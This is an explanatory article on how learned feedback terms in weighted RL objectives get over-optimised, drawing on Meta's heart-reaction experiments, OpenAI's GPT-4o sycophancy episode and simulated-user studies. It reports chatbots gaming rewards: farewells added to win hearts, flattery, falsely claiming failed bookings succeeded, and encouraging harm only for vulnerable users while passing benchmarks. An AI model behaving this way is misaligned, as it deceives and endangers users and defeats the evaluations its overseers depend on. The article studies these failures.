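# Over-optimisation of a learned feedback term in weighted multi-objective training

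## What a weighted objective with a learned feedback term is

A weighted objective is a single training score that adds together several scores, each multiplied by a weight. Developers use weighted objectives in reinforcement learning, usually the last stage in training a chatbot. The model writes responses, a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. One score is rarely enough, because a chatbot has to get the answer right, stay within limits on things like safety and length, and leave people satisfied. A training run produces millions of responses, too many for people to judge, so developers train a second model to predict what people would think of each one. Its prediction is the learned feedback term, which is added to the sum. The prediction contains errors, and training can raise the score by exploiting them, which may make the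 answers worse.

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the objective is

$$J(x,y) = w_g\,G(x,y) + w_c\,C(x,y) + w_f\,F(x,y).$$

The goal term $G$ scores success at the task. For a maths question, it might be 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if not. The constraint term $C$ scores compliance with a limit, for instance by subtracting points for every hundred words over a maximum length. The feedback term $F$ comes from a reward model, which is trained to score responses as people would. The three $w$'s are nominal weights. The developer sets them, but they do not by themselves determine how strongly each term influences training. All three terms are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the true objective, which is what the designers want.

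*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reward of roughly this shape for a reasoning model. Rules score answers to maths and coding problems for correctness and format, while a reward model scores answers to general questions for helpfulness or safety. A further reward equals the share of words in the model's written reasoning that belong to the target language. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) uses explicit weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for a prediction of whether a user would leave a heart reaction. Both systems score each response only on the terms suited to its prompt, so no single response receives the whole sum. The terms still compete because they all train the same model. Meta's helpfulness and safety scores also come from reward models, so the goal and constraint terms can contain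 learned errors too.

### Training the feedback term

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then links scores to choices. In the form that *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) gives, with $r$ for the reward model's score, the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ is

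$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, averaged over all pairs, where $y^+$ is the response the labeller preferred. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers $y^+$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves it unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of usefulness.

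The labeller can also be a model. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek-AI had an earlier chatbot, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair four times with the responses in random order, and kept the 66,000 pairs whose averaged judgements showed a clear preference. It also balanced the preferred and rejected responses for length so that the reward model could not simply learn to favour long answers.

The feedback term can also be trained on yes/no reactions from users, which cost less to collect. Han and colleagues took a million responses from Meta's chatbot, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and labelled each response 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 otherwise. Their reward model outputs a probability $p$, and the loss is $-\log p$ for a response with a heart and $-\log(1-p)$ for one without. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so the team raised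 the share to 10% in the training data. The output is therefore more reliable for predicting which of two responses is likelier to get a heart than for estimating the actual chance of one. The zeros are also ambiguous, since many satisfied users presumably press nothing.

The reward model learns which features went with approval in its data, and some of those features are poor guides to quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward a confident answer that is wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if many preferred responses happen to be detailed or polite, a Bradley–Terry model may give more credit for detail and politeness everywhere, even on prompts where neither matters.

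Such shortcuts do limited harm on responses like those in the training data, because they agree with the labels most of the time. On responses unlike the training data, the labels no longer constrain the score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an example. Suppose labellers compare step-by-step answers only with other step-by-step answers, and direct answers only with other direct answers. The reward model can rank the answers within each group perfectly and still add any fixed amount to the score of every step-by-step answer, because no comparison in the data would expose the mistake. If it adds 5 points, training on that score will shift the chatbot towards step-by-step answers on every prompt, whether or not they are useful. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons of the same kind would remain excellent throughout.

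### Training the policy

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing responses. The simplest way to apply an objective to it is best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses to a prompt, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. On its own, this only filters the output of a finished model. To train the model, the developer updates it on the highest-scoring responses and repeats the process, as Han and colleagues did with $N=4$ over some 10,000 steps. A larger $N$ finds better responses, but it also gives the procedure more chances to pick one whose score is partly due to a mistake in $F$.

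In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy generates a response and the objective scores it, while a second network, the value model, estimates the expected score at each point in the text. The advantage is the actual score minus the expected score. PPO raises the probability of word choices with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set ratio in one update. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so PPO needs a lot of memory and compute.

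DeepSeek-AI used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares responses with one another. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $n$ responses (16 in DeepSeek's runs) with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

Four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Rewards of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 produce the same advantages. So if all the responses to a prompt are correct and within limits, $G$ and $C$ don't affect the advantages, and what the policy learns from that prompt depends on small differences in $F$, which produce advantages as large as big differences would.

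All three methods commonly come with a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, normally the one it started as. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and it equals zero when the two models behave identically. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

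where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. PPO charges the penalty word by word inside the reward, and GRPO adds it to the loss. The reasoning behind it is that the reference model's ordinary responses resemble those the reward model has seen labels for, while strong optimisation, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it, pushes the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

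The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, though, so a small, targeted change in behaviour can exploit a flaw in the reward model while adding little KL. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested the penalty using a large "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement and smaller reward models that learned from its labels. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training earlier, although they caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. DeepSeek-AI set $\beta$ at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so its penalty measured distance from the original model only for the first 400 steps.

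### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. This is popularly restated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". Over-optimisation is the form this takes in training, where the proxy keeps rising after the true objective has stopped improving and begun to fall. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised chatbot gets higher scores from the reward model on new prompts as well as old ones, but those scores no longer reflect what people want. Lambert's examples include confident, wordy answers that help nobody, and the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

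Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart. The mildest is regressional: selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. If a reward model's score is true quality plus random error from inconsistent labels, the top scorer among a hundred responses is partly good and partly lucky. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of any gain in score that is real equals

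$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If the variance of the error is half the variance of quality, two thirds of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that, under these assumptions, quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly, so regressional error alone cannot make the model worse.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to values at which its earlier relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, longer answers may always have been better among the labelled responses, so the reward model rewards extra length without limit, and the policy ends up writing pages where a paragraph would do. Gao and colleagues saw excessively long answers like these in other experiments, and they expect extremal effects to be the main cause of the eventual fall in gold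 score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

In the causal variant, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. Users of Meta's chatbot often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly. A policy that adds a warm goodbye to every reply recreates the conditions in which users leave hearts without improving the conversation.

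Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Users who want a chatbot to endorse some view could press the heart whenever it does, knowing that their reactions will become training data. Han and colleagues report that production feedback is occasionally adversarial. The policy itself might also manipulate its evaluator. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed manipulating AI judges and rewriting software tests among the known forms of reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the reward by exploiting its errors.

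The four variants of Goodhart's law often occur together. For simplicity, Manheim and Garrabrant analyse a single proxy, but they note that using several leads to similar dynamics, so the law still applies to an objective with three terms.

### Crowding out and exploited errors

A weighted objective can also lose quality without any measurement error, because its terms conflict. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Suppose version A of a chatbot scores 80 for helpfulness and 60 for approval, version B scores 70 and 75, and version C scores 65 and 70. C is not on the front because B beats it on both objectives. The choice between A and B depends on how much each objective matters, which the weights are supposed to express. Meta's runs showed this kind of trade-off. Raising the heart weight from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the predicted-heart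 score further and reduced helpfulness further.

Crowding out happens when a term measures its target correctly but worsens results on the other objectives too much. Users tend not to reward refusals, even proper ones, so a reward model that correctly predicts their feedback still works against safety. DeepSeek's language reward is a clearer example, because counting words in the target language leaves little room for error. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the reasoning in one language, left maths scores about level and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek-AI accepted the loss for readability. A developer who doesn't want such a trade-off can change the weights.

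An exploited error is worse, because the developer gets nothing in exchange. DeepSeek-AI also saw its learned helpfulness reward rise during training while results on CodeForces, a competitive-programming benchmark, fell. It attributed this to reward hacking, confined the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, and used no learned reward on reasoning tasks. Crowding out could produce the same two curves if the responses had become more helpful at the expense of programming skill. Testing whether people prefer the new responses would distinguish the two explanations.

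This second failure, a learned term rising through its own errors, is the main subject here, and crowding out aggravates it. Take an exploit that adds $\Delta F$ to the feedback score and costs $\Delta G$ and $\Delta C$ on the other terms. It pays whenever

$$w_f\,\Delta F > w_g\,\Delta G + w_c\,\Delta C.$$

With $\Delta F = 2$, $\Delta G = 0.5$, $\Delta C = 0$ and $w_g = 1$, the exploit increases the weighted sum of the three terms at any feedback weight above 0.25. A larger feedback weight therefore rewards exploits that the goal and constraint terms would otherwise have prevented. Some exploits don't worsen either of those terms, so they increase the sum at any positive feedback weight and only the KL penalty counts against them.

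## Two chatbots trained on user reactions

Meta and OpenAI have both described what happened when they added user reactions to the reward for a public chatbot. Meta compared three weights for user reactions in a controlled test and published most of the numbers. OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT, withdrew it within days and later explained, without numbers, what it thought had gone wrong. Experiments with simulated users provide some of the missing evidence by showing what a model learns when approval is its only reward.

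### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues first had to choose which reaction to reward. They tested how hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down were associated with retention (whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first trying the chatbot), controlling for how heavily the person used it on the first day. Hearts had the strongest positive association, and thumbs-down had a negative one. This correlation is their main statistical evidence that a heart indicates satisfaction. However, someone who already likes the chatbot will tend both to leave hearts and to come back, so the result doesn't show that a reply designed to get a heart makes users more likely to return.

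On 5,000 conversations from after the training period, the model that predicts hearts had an 85% chance of scoring a message with a heart above one without. Its scores barely correlated with length (r = 0.10), so padding messages would do little to raise the policy's score. To check whether the model could forecast the effect of a new release, the team took ten candidate versions of the chatbot that Meta had already tested on users, had each one answer the same 10,000 prompts, and averaged the predicted scores. The averages correlated with the live changes in heart rate at r = 0.95. Han and colleagues concluded that Meta could use the predictor to block bad updates, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

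Next they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the heart weight, with helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 throughout. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live heart rate, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Mean predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
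| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains in hearts are large in percentage terms, but the base is very small. A 28% rise means going from roughly 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from under 1% to about 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive version.

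Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret, because only the differences between a Bradley–Terry model's scores are meaningful. If the reported scores are on the scale used in training, the moderate version's gap of 0.07 means a labeller would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time, which is a small loss. On the same assumption, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 corresponds to about 56%, which is large enough to matter.

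Some of the change in behaviour may have been what users wanted. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by at most 2%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and said goodbye more often. The aggressive version answered a user who was typing gibberish with "Bye!" turn after turn. Han and colleagues recorded visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version seems to have done it too. Its share of messages with "bye" nearly tripled, and in one of their examples comparing it with the baseline, a high-scoring reply answers a greeting with a farewell.

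### Why saying "bye" paid

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have a heart as the average message, so the predictor learned to score goodbyes higher. The policy then produced goodbyes more often, whether or not the user was ready to leave, which is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Follow-up questions probably became rarer because they keep the conversation going, while users tend to give hearts at the end.

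Most of the 28% gain must have come from something other than the goodbyes, presumably the warmer tone. The aggressive version added goodbyes to only about 2% of messages. If those messages got hearts at twice the usual rate, they raised the overall heart rate by two or three percentage points. The team found the problem by reading replies and counting words, and could not have found it from the heart rate alone.

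Training could exploit the predictor despite its correlation of r = 0.95 with live behaviour, partly because the ten models behind that figure had not trained on the predictor, so nothing had pushed their replies towards its errors. The figure also compares averages over 10,000 prompts, and an average can be accurate while the score for one reply, such as a farewell to someone typing gibberish, is badly wrong.

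The main explanation is that the correlation measures agreement with hearts, and hearts did go up. The mean predicted score rose by 18% and 33% in the two heart-trained versions, and live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28% respectively. So the predictor still worked after training, on average across users. Getting a heart was less closely linked to having a good conversation, and the correlation doesn't test that link. Han and colleagues list stronger reward models among the most promising remedies. A stronger model would help with replies that score well but get no hearts, but it would do much less about replies that get hearts for the wrong reason.

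The way Meta combined the terms made the exploit easier, because each reward scored only its own set of prompts: instruction and reasoning prompts for helpfulness, adversarial prompts for safety, and prompts from real users for hearts. The helpfulness reward therefore did not penalise a needless goodbye in reply to a heart prompt. The separation also changes what the weight does. When only the heart predictor scores a set of four replies, the same reply ranks first whether the weight is 0.1 or 0.3, so the weight has to act mainly through how much each task contributes to training. Han and colleagues accordingly speak of an "optimization budget", and one would have to measure effective influence to know how much of it hearts received. They suggest that a future version should reward hearts only on replies that also score high for helpfulness.

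They also relied on the safety term to offset the heart predictor's known bias against proper refusals. The team tried using a small classifier to filter such cases out of the predictor's training data, but saw little improvement and left them in. Safety violations then rose by 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points on the test prompts, so the safety term only partly offset the bias. Tripling the heart weight did not increase violations further, which is odd if the heart reward caused the rise, and some of the rise may be noise.

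### OpenAI's thumbs-up reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please the user at the expense of honesty. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

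OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. ChatGPT's training reward combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets the chatbot draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". This could happen without anyone lowering the primary reward's weight, because a new term that favours agreeable answers gives the policy another way to raise its total reward, and the existing terms then determine less of what it learns.

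Before the release, some expert testers thought that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. Offline tests, in which the model answers fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, however, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the release process, so it had no measurements to support the testers' impression. The company released the model on the basis of the favourable results and later called that the wrong decision.

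Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers had built many candidate versions of the chatbot. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of the one known internally as HH and were more likely to return the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Meta's reward had pushed its chatbot the other way, towards ending conversations too soon, although both companies had meant to reward satisfaction.

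According to their reporting, an internal review found that the cause was giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more tentative in its published explanation, which it called an early assessment, and wrote only that each of several changes may have played a part. It published no reward weights, no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and no ablations (training runs repeated with one component removed), so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs reward contributed.

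It may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version the company had just returned to. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to shape its models. At least part of the problem therefore predates the April recipe. The episode is strong evidence of how a release process can miss sycophancy, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a given weight on user feedback.

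### What OpenAI has reported since

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It did not explain what had changed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a new sycophancy score that the company computed on conversations resembling real use and used as a training reward. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early live tests of the fast model, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The system's router, which decides which model answers a message, still learns from signals that include user reactions, such as when users switch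 models and which responses they prefer.

The sycophancy score is a proxy. If the offline test used the same scoring method as the reward, the improvement partly shows that training raised the number it was designed to raise. The live figures are better evidence because they come from ordinary traffic, although a grader still had to decide which replies were sycophantic. Outside researchers have found improvements too. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, mentions a study from the City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

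By August 2026 OpenAI's published tests had shifted towards particular harms. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy. It reports tests of long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers. On self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with policy, against 96.7% for the model it replaced. Live testing showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI released the model while promising to investigate the discrepancy. The offline tests had flagged a problem that did not appear in live testing, whereas in April 2025 they had missed the problem.

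### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2%

Both companies trained on user feedback alongside other rewards. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used only user feedback. They started with a small Llama 3 model that had already received safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. The team trained the chatbot to produce more of what got a thumbs-up and less of what got a thumbs-down, collected new conversations, and repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising.

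The researchers built four settings in which approval and good behaviour conflict. In the first, users describe a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approve of encouragement. In the second, users ask the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool fails and they cannot see the error. In the third, users are undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, and rate a later conversation more highly if they went ahead. In the fourth, users ask political questions and reward agreement. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and endorsing extreme political views. The team found similar behaviour with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

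In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for people seeking something like therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that setting with a mixed population. Some simulated users had background notes implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and these users approved of harmful encouragement. The other users were described as independent and preferred sound advice. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model still encouraged them in harmful behaviour while advising the other 98% properly. It did so even when the notes did not mention gullibility, as long as some other cue distinguished the two groups. Training rewards the model for telling the groups apart, because treating them differently gets the most approval. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information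 about who will grade it.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity missed much of this behaviour because they don't contain the cues that trigger it. Scores often did not change even when every user in training had been vulnerable, and when only 2% had been, scores did not differ from the original model's.

The obvious remedies also worked poorly. The team mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, which resembles Meta's arrangement of running safety training on separate prompts. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell, but benchmark scores improved, so the model looked safer than it was. The team also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for example by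 raising doubts about the weather. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users approve of bad behaviour, so the study shows what happens if such users exist but not how common they are. The assumed 2% is plausible, though. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that people prone to delusional thinking, who may be especially vulnerable to constant validation, could make up 5% to 15% of the population. The main runs also had no reward for correctness or helpfulness, so they show the direction in which user approval can push a model, but not how large its weight must be to overcome such terms.

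### Approval as both reward and test

In all three cases, the measure used to choose a model was close to the one used to train it. Meta trained on predicted hearts and counted hearts in its live test. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward, and its A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Williams and colleagues chose to evaluate the version with the highest simulated approval, reasoning that a developer would pick it.

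The live test would have exposed Meta's policy if it had raised the predictor's score without getting more hearts. But a policy that gets real hearts for bad reasons passes the same test, and the more successfully training has exploited those reasons, the better the result looks. Problems that affect only a small vulnerable group are even harder to detect, because a drastic change in how the chatbot treats 2% of users barely changes the average over all users. Evidence from outside the reward revealed the problems at Meta and OpenAI: a count of the word "bye", a reading of transcripts, unease among a few testers, and public complaints.

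OpenAI has since described two checks that use its traffic differently. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, uses people's responses to find conversations where the model may have done something wrong, instead of treating them as a score to improve. A reasoning model then diagnoses the fault. The second check, Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. Graders then search the new replies for undesired behaviour and estimate how often it will occur after release. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* compares those estimates with the rates seen later, for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half. The simulation was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases, and more accurate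 than tests on deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases where they could be compared.

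## Why a weighted sum lets one term crowd out the others

Suppose an objective gives a weight of 0.5 to the goal, 0.3 to the constraint and 0.2 to predicted feedback. A user shows the chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. Response A explains the flaw and scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 on the three terms. Response B praises the plan and mentions the flaw in passing. It scores 0.6 on the goal, 0.8 on the constraint and some number $f$ on feedback. The totals are

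$$J_A = 0.5(0.8) + 0.3(0.9) + 0.2(0.6) = 0.79, \qquad J_B = 0.5(0.6) + 0.3(0.8) + 0.2f = 0.54 + 0.2f.$$

B has the higher total once $f$ exceeds 1.25. At $f = 2$ its total is 0.94, and training reinforces the flattery even though B is worse on both of the other terms.

A weighted sum trades its terms at a fixed rate, however bad the answer gets. Here one extra point of feedback makes up for 0.4 points lost on the goal. A response that scores zero on both the goal and the constraint still beats A if its feedback score is above 3.95. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) calls this property "fully compensatory". Cutting the feedback weight to 0.05 raises B's threshold from 1.25 to 3.2 but doesn't remove it, whereas an upper limit on the feedback score would. If $f$ could not exceed 1, B's total could not exceed 0.74, but Bradley–Terry scores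 have no upper limit.

B's win is a failure only if $f$ overestimates how much people would like the response, or if the weights don't reflect what the designers want.

### What the objective leaves out

The weights cover only the terms in the objective, so losing something the objective omits does not lower the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a designer who cares about several attributes but can put only some of them into the objective. The attributes all draw on a shared, limited resource. The paper proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resource on a scored attribute and get a higher score, so the state could not have been final.

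Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The designer values all four equally, and the squares of their values can add up to at most 100, which represents users' finite attention. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total value of 16. Optimisation helps at first, because small sacrifices of diversity and well-being allow large gains in revenue and engagement. The total can reach 20, with every attribute at 5. But the objective is still rising, so optimisation continues. If no attribute can drop below zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at 0, for a total of 14.1, less than at the start.

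The loss can be much larger if the omitted attributes can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the loss is unlimited when pushing any attribute far enough leads to impossible or bad states. Diminishing returns and rising costs typically create this situation.

In a chatbot, the shared resource might be reply length or the user's patience. Meta's heart reward did not account for follow-up questions, and they became rarer.

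The theorem assumes that optimisation continues until the score can rise no further, but developers usually stop well before that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that small improvements in the score do improve the true value if the objective contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resource they use, and the optimiser wastes nothing. An incomplete objective can therefore be useful for a limited amount of optimisation.

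### When raising one reward can lower another

An objective that omits nothing can still have the wrong weights. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to raise one reward in the hope of raising another. Write $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the average rewards that policy $\pi$ earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

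$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the score and makes the outcome worse.

In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is safe because no combination of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

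The robot has eight options, but a language model can adjust the probability of every response, and with that freedom almost no proxies are safe. Skalse and colleagues considered sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy along with every slight shift in its probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because average reward is linear in how often the model does each thing, so if two rewards increase fastest in different directions, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. The result also holds when only policies that score near the maximum on the proxy are considered.

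Suppose all three terms are free of error, and the designers want weights of 0.5 on the goal, 0.3 on the second term and 0.1 on feedback, but they have set the feedback weight to 0.2. A change that gains 1 point of feedback and loses 0.3 points on the goal raises the training objective by 0.05 and lowers the true one by 0.05. If the policy can make that change, the objective is hackable.

For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified and excluded. But the theorem doesn't help a developer find such a proxy, and there is no reason to expect a learned reward model to be one.

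Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, including a pair that training would never move between. Skalse and colleagues call this arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a definition closer to what developers fear, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under that definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

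### Misweighted rewards in experiments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran early systematic experiments on this question in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulations: traffic control, a government's response to COVID-19, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Four of the rewards had the right terms with the wrong weights. The other five either measured the wrong quantity or measured the right one over too small an area. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some network size.

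In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded the agent for high average speed. Agents with small networks merged the car they controlled onto the highway, while those with larger networks stopped it on the ramp so that the more numerous cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the stopped car was stuck. The change was hard to predict from the behaviour of the smaller networks.

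As networks grew, only one of the four misweighted rewards led to failure, compared with four of the five rewards with other flaws. The harmful one penalised lane changes too lightly. But the count depends on how hard one optimises. In a longer run on the Atari game, training on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Most of the nine flawed rewards correlated positively with the true reward, so a positive correlation did not guarantee safety.

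Those agents were small and had hand-written rewards. Wang and colleagues describe exploits in language models that become more serious as the models become more capable, from padding and flattery to fabricated reasoning and then to tampering with the evaluation.

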